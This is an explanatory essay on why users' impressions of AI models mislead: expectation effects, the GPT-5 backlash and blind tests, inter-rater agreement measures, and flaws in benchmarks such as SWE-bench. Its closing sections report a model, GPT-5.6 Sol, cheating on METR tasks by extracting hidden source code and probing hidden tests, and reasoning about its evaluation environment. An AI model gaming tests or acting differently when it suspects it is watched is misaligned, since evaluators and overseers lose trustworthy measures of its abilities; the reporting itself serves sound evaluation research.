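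Morabito and colleagues report that the gap between the two groups had narrowed after the three tasks but had not fully closed. The description had no clear effect on the quality of the finished work, which improved with the strength of the actual model, but it did affect how people worked. On the acronym task, the oversold group sent more and shorter messages and submitted work that was about twice as close to the model's wording.

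The paper's description of the procedure puts the opening survey before the web page, in which case the page could not have caused the gap in that survey. The rest of the paper is written as if the page came first, so this may be a mistake in the write-up. If the survey did come first, the gap arose by chance when the researchers formed the groups, and some narrowing afterwards would be expected anyway, because unusually high or low averages tend to move back towards normal.

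The experiment by Morabito and colleagues is good evidence that a description can shift ratings, but it doesn't show what share of a rating the description accounts for. Their data therefore don't support their further conclusion that users' ratings reflect the management of expectations at least as much as the model. They found that people's impressions changed depending on whether the model had met their expectations, and found no link between that change and the quality of people's work. However, GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated with human raters' at only 0.30. The human raters agreed with each other no better. With such a noisy measure, the experiment could easily have missed a real link between quality and impressions.

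Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, found a difference of similar size with a made-up brand. They offered 365 people in the United Kingdom two versions of a model called Gregale, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Both were GPT-4o mini. Of the 173 people who also saw an energy label, 68 chose the greener three-star version. They reported lower satisfaction than the others (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and rated the quality lower. If one person were drawn at random from each group, the one who had picked five stars would be the more satisfied about 63% of the time, counting ties as half. But participants chose their own version, and people who pick the greener one may be less enthusiastic about AI to begin with.

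### When expectations matter less

People's expectations of a product do not always affect how they judge it after using it. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse. For part of the session, they told the students that machine learning was steadying the cursor, or that a sensor was adapting it to their heart rate. The students expected to do better with the supposed AI, but afterwards they found the mouse no easier to use, and their speed and accuracy were the same. The researchers chose the sample size to detect medium effects, so the study could have missed a small one.

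Expectations probably have more influence on the impression that a model has become "warmer" than on a task like clicking on a target, because people see at once whether they hit the target but get no such feedback on warmth. Consistent with this, Morabito and colleagues found their largest differences on the acronym task, which has no right answer. But that task always came last, so the effect may instead have grown with time.

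None of these experiments varied the price. A user who pays $200 a month for a model might expect more of it or want to believe the money was well spent. Researchers could easily test this by telling people different prices for the same model.

Experience with AI doesn't seem to stop expectations from affecting people's judgement. In Morabito and colleagues' experiment, the descriptions affected frequent chatbot users as much as anyone else. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) asked people to judge the reasoning in comments labelled as the work of a human, an AI or both. Trust ratings differed by about 0.76 points between the human and AI labels, and the labels still influenced participants who knew and used AI more. Professional model reviewers may be less influenced than these participants, but they should not assume so.

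### The GPT-5 backlash and a public blind test

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some users had lost a working routine, or suspected that ChatGPT's new automatic model picker was sending their requests to cheaper models. Others missed a model's personality. One user wrote in a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that GPT-4o "had this warmth and understanding that felt... human". Within days OpenAI agreed to bring GPT-4o back, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that people's attachment to particular models seemed stronger than their attachment to earlier technology.

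Users who called GPT-5 colder had noticed a real change. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI had deliberately made the new model less effusive and less flattering, and had cut sycophantic responses from 14.5% to under 6%. It was still unclear whether people who said they preferred GPT-4o would choose its answers if they couldn't see the model's name.

An anonymous developer built a website that showed visitors two answers to the same prompt, one from GPT-5 and one from GPT-4o, and asked them to pick the better one. After 5, 10 or 20 rounds, it revealed which model the visitor had favoured. VentureBeat reports that, among people who posted their results, a slight majority had preferred GPT-5 and a substantial share had preferred GPT-4o.

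These results are weak evidence about users in general, because visitors chose whether to take the test and whether to post the outcome. A GPT-4o loyalist who found she had picked GPT-5 had more reason to post than one who got the result she expected. VentureBeat reports 213,000 views but not the number of votes.

Individual results are also weaker evidence than they look. A visitor with no preference would get a score of 12–8 or more uneven about half of the time over 20 rounds, and 4–1 or 5–0 about 38% of the time in the five-round version. She would get 15–5 or more uneven over 20 rounds only about 4% of the time, so that result is fairly good evidence of a preference, at least on those prompts.

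However, the site removed some of the differences people were arguing about. Its developer told both models to answer briefly and without formatting, because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which". One complaint quoted by VentureBeat was that GPT-5 had answered with a single sentence where its predecessor would have written a cheerful little paragraph, and visitors could learn little about that difference from short, plain answers. The site also used a GPT-5 model that does not reason before answering, visitors did not write the prompts, and the site could not reproduce months of conversation with a familiar assistant.

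Someone who says "I want GPT-4o back" may simply like its style, and a benchmark result cannot refute that preference. She may also believe that she can recognise GPT-4o, which is a factual claim and could be wrong. The voting site tested only preference. Testing recognition would have required asking visitors which model wrote each answer and counting how often they were right. A visitor who consistently picks GPT-4o's answers without seeing the names prefers its text, whether or not she can identify it. If she praises GPT-4o by name but picks GPT-5's answers on prompts like her own, the name is probably influencing her opinion, although she may still prefer GPT-4o in long conversations.

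A user might also feel that the restored GPT-4o differed from the version that was withdrawn. Neither Platformer nor VentureBeat reports evidence that it did, and the voting site could not have tested this because it compared GPT-4o with GPT-5, not with an earlier version of GPT-4o. A change in the weights, the system prompt or the user's own suspicions after the dispute could produce the feeling. To tell these causes apart, the user would need answers saved before the withdrawal, new answers to the same prompts in the same set-up, and a reader who did not know which were which.

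### Misjudging one's own productivity

People can also misjudge how a tool affects their own work even when they know which tool they are using. The best-known evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from these projects, and for nearly all of the tasks a virtual coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

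The researchers measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1,

so a negative value means that AI saves time. Before the tasks, the programmers forecast an S of −24%. After the study they put it at −20%. The measured value was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. Even the low end of that interval is far from what the programmers believed. They logged their own working times, but other measures of time gave similar results.

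The same programmers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take long. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI. Judging how much time AI saved is probably harder because a programmer does each task only once and has to imagine how long it would have taken without AI. Her estimates can be wrong in the same direction on every task. Screen recordings showed that when AI was allowed, programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time prompting, waiting, checking the output and idling. Some said that AI made the work less effortful, which may also have made it feel quicker, but the study doesn't establish this.

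The trial tests how well people assess their own productivity with and without AI, not whether they can compare two versions of a model. A programmer who is wrong about the time saved might still be right that 3.7 writes cleaner code than 3.5. The trial is relevant to impressions because someone who says "the new version makes me faster" is also guessing how fast they would have been without it.

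The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The estimated change in task time with AI was −18% for the returning group (from −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new recruits (from −15% to +9%). METR considers these figures unreliable. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR thinks it likely that AI now speeds programmers up more than it did in early 2025, but cannot say by how much. The new trial doesn't settle whether people still overestimate the gain.

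In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR tentatively suggests that they knew about the earlier trial and corrected for it, though they may also have corrected too far or do work that AI helps less. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

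### What hiding the name can and cannot do

In a blind comparison, the judge does not know which model wrote which answer. Unless the judge can work out the models' names, this removes the influence of name, price, launch publicity and brand loyalty. LLM judges need blinding too, because labels also bias their scores. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models score sets of story requirements. The models gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own work and lower scores to sets labelled as another's, regardless of which model had produced them. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that a preference score for Claude's text fell from 60% when it was labelled as Claude's to about 18% when it was labelled as Gemini's.

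Experienced users may recognise a model by its style. Suppose two models are equally good, and a tester recognises her favourite in 30% of the pairs and always votes for it when she does. In the other 70%, she votes for it half the time. Her favourite will win 30% + 35% = 65% of the comparisons and would seem clearly better. The same problem affects leaderboards that collect votes on anonymous answers.

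A simple precaution is to ask the tester after each vote which model she thinks wrote each answer. If she recognises a share q of the pairs and guesses at random on the rest, she will be right (1 + q) ÷ 2 of the time, so the tester in this example would score 65%. A score near 50% suggests that the blinding worked. A high score is harder to interpret, because she may assume that the better answer came from the model with the better reputation. If that model really is better, she will often guess right without recognising anything.

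Testers can make the models harder to recognize by giving both the same instructions about length and format, as the GPT-5 voting site did, but they can then no longer judge differences in length and format. This is sensible when testing which model reasons better, but it defeats the purpose when testing which is more pleasant to talk to.

Blind trials are also usually short. A few rounds of single answers will not reveal a habit that becomes irritating in the third week, or a routine that a user has built around one model's quirks. In principle, an app could run a longer blind trial by switching at random between two versions every week, without showing which was active, and asking for a rating each Friday. But each user would give only ten ratings in ten weeks, and would probably spot the switches if the versions differed noticeably in style.

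## How far evaluators agree with one another

Two people who read the same pair of answers, without knowing which models wrote them, may prefer different ones. If people often disagree, one person's preference is a poor guide to another's. Researchers measure agreement in several ways, and the simplest can greatly overstate it.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. Its weakness is that even judges who don't read the answers will sometimes agree. If each tosses a coin to choose between model A's answer and model B's, they will agree on about half of the pairs. If each picks A at random 80% of the time, they will both pick A on 64% of the pairs and both pick B on 4%, agreeing on 68% in total.

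Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what chance alone would produce, given how often each judge chooses each model. Suppose two judges agree on 80 of 100 pairs. If each prefers model A half the time, the expected agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. If each prefers model A 80% of the time, the expected agreement is 0.68 and kappa is (0.8 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32 = 0.375.

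The lower figure reflects a real weakness, because two judges who each prefer A 80% of the time would be little help to someone who wanted to know where B does better. Out of 100 pairs, one judge prefers B on 20, and the other agrees with her on only 10 of those. When both judges split their votes evenly, they agree on 40 of the 50 pairs on which she prefers B.

Kappa can also understate agreement. If A really is better on most pairs, the judges' shared preference for it isn't luck, but kappa counts the resulting agreement as chance. Some researchers therefore report an adjusted version called PABAK, which assumes that judges with two options would agree half of the time by chance, whatever their preferences. In the example, PABAK is 0.6 for both pairs of judges. Kappa is the better measure of whether judges respond to individual answers, but a poor measure of whether they agree on which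 model is better overall, since two judges who each prefer A 80% of the time agree that A is better.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges who sort the same items into categories. Krippendorff's alpha also works for larger groups, for judges who each saw only some of the items, and for ordered scales, on which a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1. It equals 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement), so 1 again means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. The intraclass correlation is for numerical scores, such as marks out of ten. It measures the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between judges and random error.

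An intraclass correlation can describe the reliability of one judge or of the average of several, and it is higher for the average. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated responses from language models, and the intraclass correlation for the average of all nine was 0.996. The typical correlation between two of them was 0.967, which is still very high and suggests that the responses differed in obvious ways or that the criteria left little room for opinion.

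### Agreement about chatbots' answers

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports some of the best-known figures on evaluator agreement. In the study, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. When two people both chose a winner on the first part of a question, they chose the same one 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When ties counted as a third possible verdict, agreement fell to 63%, compared with 33% by chance. On a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, these results are about 0.62 and 0.45.

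The 81% excludes every pair that either judge found too close to call, and people are most likely to disagree about those pairs. The models were also very unequal, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which won only 2% of its coding comparisons. Someone comparing two recent versions of the same model will see far more close pairs, so other people will probably agree with her less often than these students agreed with each other.

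Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". To check these votes, *Chatbot Arena* (2024) had graduate students at Berkeley judge a sample of the same pairs. The students did not know which models had written the answers, and they spent three to five minutes on each pair checking facts with a search engine. The paper reports that the students and visitors agreed 72% to 83% of the time and concludes that the votes are of decent quality.

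However, GPT-4 Turbo was in every pair and usually won, so chance agreement was high. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's win rates and are rough because they ignore ties.

| Rival to GPT-4 Turbo | Judges | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Two experts | 90% | 79% | 0.51 |
| Llama-2-13B | Visitor and expert 1 | 73% | 75% | −0.07 |
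| Llama-2-13B | Visitor and expert 2 | 78% | 73% | 0.18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Two experts | 79% | 76% | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Visitor and expert 1 | 74% | 67% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Visitor and expert 2 | 83% | 71% | 0.42 |

By this estimate, most of the agreement came from a shared preference for GPT-4 Turbo, which visitors and experts each chose in at least 76% of comparisons. They agreed on which model was better overall, but much less on which answer was better in a given comparison. Agreement about the models is enough for a leaderboard, but a reader who sees one screenshot and one stranger's opinion of it needs people to agree about individual answers, and the evidence that they do is weak.

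Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that agreement depends heavily on what researchers ask people to judge. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people compared 100 pairs of model outputs on four defined criteria and gave each pair one of four labels, two of them for ties. All three chose the same label for 70 pairs and three different labels for only five, so two judges agreed about 78% of the time on average. This is slightly below the 81% from MT-Bench, but chance agreement with four labels would be only about 25%. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.71. The paper concludes that the task is "objectively decidable rather than a matter of taste". The students who judged coding answers for Itzhak and colleagues reached 0.80, though only on short, clear-cut pairs.

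People agree much less about persuasion and creative writing. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed 56% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive, with an alpha of 0.118. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared creative writing by models that reason before answering with writing by models that don't. Their raw agreement was barely above 50% and alpha averaged 0.070, so one person's preference was almost useless for predicting another's.

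Some figures for creative writing look better because they are raw agreement, not corrected for chance. In *Frankentext* (2025), three people judged 30 stories that language models had assembled from random fragments of text. They judged the stories one at a time, and their agreement ranged from 67% to 97% depending on the question. But some questions, such as whether the story was coherent, had only two possible answers. If nearly every story was coherent, two people could agree 97% of the time even if neither could pick out the incoherent ones.

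Judging advice can be just as difficult, at least for LLM judges. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three LLMs labeled treatment advice under the headings Manage, Visit and Resource. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.118 and never reached 0.5. For Resource, raw agreement was high, but kappa was low because nearly all the labels were the same.

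These studies used different models, judges and questions, so the difference between 0.71 and 0.07 does not measure the effect of clear criteria. But it is large enough to matter for how people interpret impressions. If a user says that a model gets more of their sums right, another user could probably confirm it, but little more than half of readers may agree that it writes better stories.

### Why evaluators disagree

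Low agreement could mean that the judges were careless, or that they applied the same word differently. The three LLM judges of treatment advice received identical instructions, yet Llama accepted nearly every answer under Manage and Visit, while Olmo and Qwen were stricter. Similarly, one human user might call a short answer "lazy", while another might use the word only for an unfinished one.

Judgements of safety also seem to depend on standards that judges don't share. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared LLM judges on BeaverTails, a collection of safety-labelled examples. Every pair of judges disagreed on between 10% and 20% of the samples, even when the models came from the same family. The paper predicts more disagreement among human judges, as earlier studies found. If so, a second human team labelling the same collection could change more than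 3,000 to 6,000 labels.

People may also understand the criteria in the same way but care about different things. In the study of psychological depth, one annotator preferred the reasoning models' writing 70% to 80% of the time on most qualities, while another chose it only 30% of the time for engagement and 37% overall. The annotators' comments suggested that they noticed similar features but ranked them differently. Some valued a clear story over emotional immediacy, and others did the reverse. The paper treats this finding as exploratory, which is appropriate with only seven annotators. If each judged about 30 pairs, as the percentages suggest, an annotator with no preference would have a one in ten chance of choosing the reasoning models 37% of the time or less. The results of the annotator who favoured those models are harder to explain by chance.

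Evaluators sometimes disagree because the material supports more than one verdict. The *Chatbot Arena* researchers attributed most of the disagreement between their experts to prompts with no correct answer, where either response could reasonably win. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tests this more directly, using texts that three people had sorted into categories. The researchers set aside one person's labels and checked whether the other two people agreed. In the seven studies with more reliable human labels, 13 language models matched the set-aside labels about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, and 66% when they disagreed.

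The fall to 66% suggests that the texts, or the instructions for sorting them, were ambiguous. If disagreements came only from one person's occasional slips, the models and the other person would still mostly agree on those texts. Human labels are often unreliable in this field. In seven of the 14 studies the paper examined, their reliability was 0.4 or less.

Researchers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If agreement rises when they define "lazy" more precisely, the criteria were unclear. If each judge gives the same verdicts a month later but still disagrees with the others, their tastes differ. If a judge reverses many of her verdicts, she may have been careless or the pairs may have been too close to call. A user can do this last test alone by judging saved answers again with the models' names hidden.

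### Experts, the crowd and Karpathy's poll

People who know more about a subject can be better judges of answers about it. *Chatbot Arena* reports that experts agreed with each other more often than with visitors, and attributes most of that gap to visitors overlooking factual errors. An advantage in spotting factual errors is easier to establish than better taste, because anyone can check the facts.

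On 27 February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model that it promoted for its knowledge, writing and emotional intelligence. The same day Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had used the model for a few days, began a public blind test on X. In his post, reproduced in Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price*, he said he had chosen five "funny/amusing" prompts to test qualities such as creativity and humour. He showed an answer from GPT-4 and one from GPT-4.5 to each prompt, asked people to vote for the better one, and planned to reveal the models' names after eight hours.

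Investing.com's article *GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 won only the first of the five votes, in which 56% preferred its version of a comic exchange of insults between the two models. It got 43% for a stand-up routine about OpenAI, 36% for the to-do list of a black hole with impostor syndrome, and 35% each for an invented literary genre and a poem by a retired search engine. Karpathy was surprised, because he thought GPT-4.5 was much better in subtle ways such as tone and cadence. According to TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 reviewed* (2025), a second-hand summary, he preferred it in all five cases and attributed the gap to "high taste", which he said let him notice things that casual users missed.

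OpenAI's own testers had also preferred the new model. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) reports win rates against GPT-4o of 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% for three classes of query. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers or queries there were. A commentator quoted in thezvi's *On GPT-4.5* links the 63% to professional queries, which are very different from a prompt for a black hole's to-do list. The two comparisons may also have used different older models. Karpathy's post names GPT-4, the predecessor of GPT-4o, although Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, reports that the poll used GPT-4o. Even so, a win rate of 57% means that testers preferred the older model on 43% of queries, so both results can be right.

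The voters' strongest preferences are unlikely to be due to chance. If only 35% of voters prefer the newer model's poem, about 43 votes are enough to rule out an even split at the usual 5% level, and a poll by someone as prominent as Karpathy almost certainly drew many more. But five prompts are too few to show which model the public prefers for humorous writing in general. As on the GPT-5 voting site, a 4–1 split over five rounds is common even when neither model is better. Even if GPT-4.5 would win the vote on 60% of such prompts, it would lose at least four out of five about 9% of the time.

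Karpathy's own preference is weaker evidence than the voters' because he knew which model had written each answer. He also began testing expecting the kind of broad, subtle improvement he remembered from GPT-4, and he reported finding it. If he had chosen GPT-4.5 all five times without knowing the names, luck would have been an unlikely explanation, since random guessing would produce that result only about 3% of the time. That would have shown that he could perceive a consistent difference, but not that his taste was better than other people's.

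He also chose the prompts. If he picked them because GPT-4.5's answers had impressed him, he was almost certain to prefer its answers on all five. The public vote would then be stronger evidence against GPT-4.5, since it lost on four examples picked by someone who admired it. He doesn't say in his post how many other prompts he tried or whether he chose these five after seeing the answers.

Other experienced users disagreed with one another. thezvi agreed with the public on four of the five prompts, and he preferred GPT-4's answer on three but thought both answers were bad in those cases. Another commentator he quotes found the difference between the poems "stark and obvious" and was shocked by the vote. thezvi still believes that GPT-4.5 writes with better taste than other models, but he warns that the idea of taste can become circular if it just means whatever people with taste prefer.

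The "better taste" explanation would be more convincing if people who claim to have it agreed with one another more than ordinary voters do when judging blind, and if their choices predicted something else, such as which poem readers still liked after a month. Karpathy's poll could not test either. In a post that thezvi quotes, Karpathy wrote that he had turned to vibe checks for lack of good benchmarks, but now feared they were misleading because they used too few samples and left too much room for confirmation bias.

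### Turning descriptions into categories

Votes are easy to compare because every voter chooses from the same options, but impressions usually come as free text. If one user calls a model "colder", another calls it "curt" and a third says it has "stopped being my friend", all three might be reporting the same change or different ones. Before researchers can compute agreement, they have to do what psychologists and social scientists call coding. They write a list of categories with definitions and examples, then have at least two people independently assign each description to a category.

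Suppose two coders each mark ten of 100 posts about a new model as complaints about coldness, but only five posts are marked by both. They agree on 90 of the 100 posts, mostly because both left 85 unmarked. The agreement expected by chance is 0.82, so kappa is only 0.44. Of the 15 posts that either coder marked, they agree on a third. If the researchers merged "cold", "curt" and "less flattering" into one category, the coders would probably agree more often, but the researchers would learn less about what had changed.

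Agreement between the coders is also different from agreement between the users. If two coders agree that one user wrote "colder" and another wrote "warmer", the coding is reliable even though the users disagree.

Researchers have applied this method to model behaviour as well as to people's posts. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts annotated the work of AI research agents as points and links in a diagram. They agreed 92.6% of the time, with a mean PABAK of 0.853. This suggests that experts can apply defined categories to something as loose as a way of reasoning. But PABAK does not account for how common each label is. If one of two labels covered 95% of the cases, the same 92.6% agreement would give a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.22.

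### How much a group of judges adds

An average of several judges is usually more reliable than one judge, because their individual errors partly cancel. If r is the reliability of a single judge, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k judges:

R = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single judge has a reliability of 0.4, the average of five independent judges has a reliability of (5 × 0.4) ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.4) = 0.77, and the average of ten has 0.87. The formula also explains the flattering figure from the nine raters, since averaging nine judges with a single-judge reliability of 0.967 gives 0.996. When judges hardly agree, averaging a few of them still gives an unreliable score. If the alpha of 0.070 for psychological depth is roughly the reliability of one judge, the average of all seven would have a reliability of about 0.35, and reaching 0.8 would take more than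 50 people.

The formula treats every disagreement as error. If people disagree because half like long, gentle answers and half like short, blunt ones, a large panel will give a very steady average that matches almost nobody's preferences. A user with firm preferences may then get better guidance from one reviewer who shares them than from the panel.

The judges also have to be independent, and people who post impressions in public seldom are. They read each other's complaints, and many test a model only after learning what to look for. When people in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4's verdict on a pair of answers, they were shown that verdict, and they were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases. Some of those changes may have corrected real mistakes, but the revised judgements were no longer independent.

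To see the cost, suppose that 40% of the variation in one person's ratings reflects the answers and 60% is error. Now imagine that everyone has read the same angry thread and that half of this error comes from it. Averaging five people reduces their individual error from 30 to 6 but leaves the shared 30 untouched. The part of the variation that reflects the answers is then

40 ÷ (40 + 30 + 6) = 0.53,

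compared with 0.77 for five independent judges. Adding a million more people would raise it only to 0.57.

Meanwhile, the group would look more trustworthy. The correlation between two of its members would be 0.7 instead of 0.4, and the Spearman–Brown formula would then give a reliability of 0.92. The popular Reddit post about GPT-4o's warmth, for example, was one description that many people endorsed after reading it. Five users who wrote down their impressions before looking at social media might have been better evidence of what had changed.

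### Agreement without validity

Independent judges can agree and still be wrong if they share a weakness. If most visitors to Chatbot Arena skip the fact-checking that took experts several minutes, they may agree that a fluent answer with a false date is the better one. If most people are drawn to longer answers, their agreement may reflect length rather than quality.

Evaluators can disagree without being wrong, since two readers who prefer different stories can both be right about what they enjoy. An author choosing a model to write with should care whether her preference is stable when she doesn't know which model she is reading, but strangers need not share it.

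Judges can also agree with one another at any given time while their standards change over the months. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines this with votes from Chatbot Arena, where many models are fixed versions that the public has judged blind for many months. If people come to think less of a model that has not changed, the cause must be a change in the voters, their prompts or the competing models. The paper's title attributes the lower opinion to rising standards. Two users may therefore agree completely that an old model is disappointing, and be right that it falls short of what they now expect but wrong that its developer has made it worse.

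## How benchmarks and elicitation hold up under the same tests

Benchmarks are appealing largely because their questions and scoring rules stay the same until somebody edits them, whereas people's standards can rise without their noticing. But people still choose which questions to include, which answers to accept as correct, and what software to put between the model and the test. In 2026, such choices changed some of the best-known scores by large amounts.

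### What a fixed test adds

A benchmark can ask far more questions than a person has patience for, which reduces the role of luck. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score (the typical error from the luck of which questions the test happens to contain) is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n),

and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. A user who is happy with 16 answers out of 20 has measured 80%, give or take about 18 points. With 12,000 questions, the margin would be 0.7 points.

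Asking every model the same questions also helps. Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 77%, each on its own set of 500 questions. The three-point gap has a standard error of 2.6 points and could easily be luck. Now suppose both answer the same 500 questions, and A alone is right on 6% while B alone is right on 3%. The standard error falls to 1.3 points, because questions that are hard for one model are mostly hard for the other too. The same gap is now fairly good evidence that A is better.

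Developers lose part of this advantage when they publish a single number without a margin of error. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reproduces two charts of the same models' GPQA scores, one from a single run and one with 95% intervals from ten runs. The charts support very different conclusions about which models are better. Developers also often advertise small gains on HumanEval, a popular coding benchmark, but it has only 164 problems, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about six points.

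Biderman and colleagues maintain lm-eval, a widely used program for running benchmarks. Anyone who knows which version and configuration file a tester used can run the same test again, which is almost never possible with an impression. But two tests with the same name may differ. Biderman and colleagues cite a comparison in which three independent programs for running MMLU gave widely different scores and ranked the models differently. A company that copies a rival's MMLU score into its own table may therefore be comparing results from two different tests.

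Companies also choose which results to publish. Biderman and colleagues describe evaluations as advertisements as well as scorecards, and say that many people who work with language models consider an hour of use at least as informative as the benchmarks. They treat this as a serious criticism of benchmarking. It is a weaker reason to trust an hour of use, which has all the sampling problems of a small test.

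### Mistakes in the answer key

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of the problem, changes the code, and solves it if the new code passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three experts reviewed each one to remove unfair problems.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one test looks for a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem, so a working solution that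 uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the problem description.

The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, which were ones that a strong model kept failing. Still, it amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, so a model that neither guessed well nor remembered the answers could score little more than 84%. Leading scores had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. With scores this close to the limit, a small lead might only mean that one model was better at guessing what the tests required.

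OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, judged 200 tasks to be broken, while engineers, working five to a task, counted 249. Both groups reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they would have missed any broken task that the filter didn't flag.

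The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 249 tasks are broken, only 66% are sound, so at least 14 of those 80 percentage points came from broken tasks. Some of these passes may be deserved, since good code can happen to satisfy an unreasonably strict test. But OpenAI also found tests so lenient that incomplete fixes pass.

A programmer who read the solution without "get_annotation" could have seen that it worked, so on that problem her impression would have been more valid than the score. But she would not have had time to read thousands of solutions. A benchmark saves that time because people write an answer key instead of judging each answer, but a mistake in the key affects every model's score, and few people look for it.

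### Memorised answers and recognised tests

A model can also do well on a benchmark because it saw the answers in training, which researchers call contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the project's release notes. Someone who tests a model on a famous riddle has the same problem, but someone who uses last month's accounts avoids it because nobody has published the answers.

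Models may also behave differently if they detect that they are being tested. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, and observed that it often reasoned about the evaluation environment. This is a bigger concern for tests of honesty than for tests of arithmetic, because detecting a test doesn't enable a model to solve harder problems. It affects everyday users' impressions less, because their requests seldom look like tests.

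### One model and three time horizons

METR's main measure of a model's ability is its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

METR detected more cheating than it had seen from any other public model in the same kind of harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On others, it put code into its trial submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained. The estimate of its time horizon depends almost entirely on how the evaluators count such attempts:

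| Detected cheating counts as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| No attempt (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | – |

Each rule has a drawback. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. The figure of 270 hours is also an extrapolation, since it is far beyond the longest tasks in the test.

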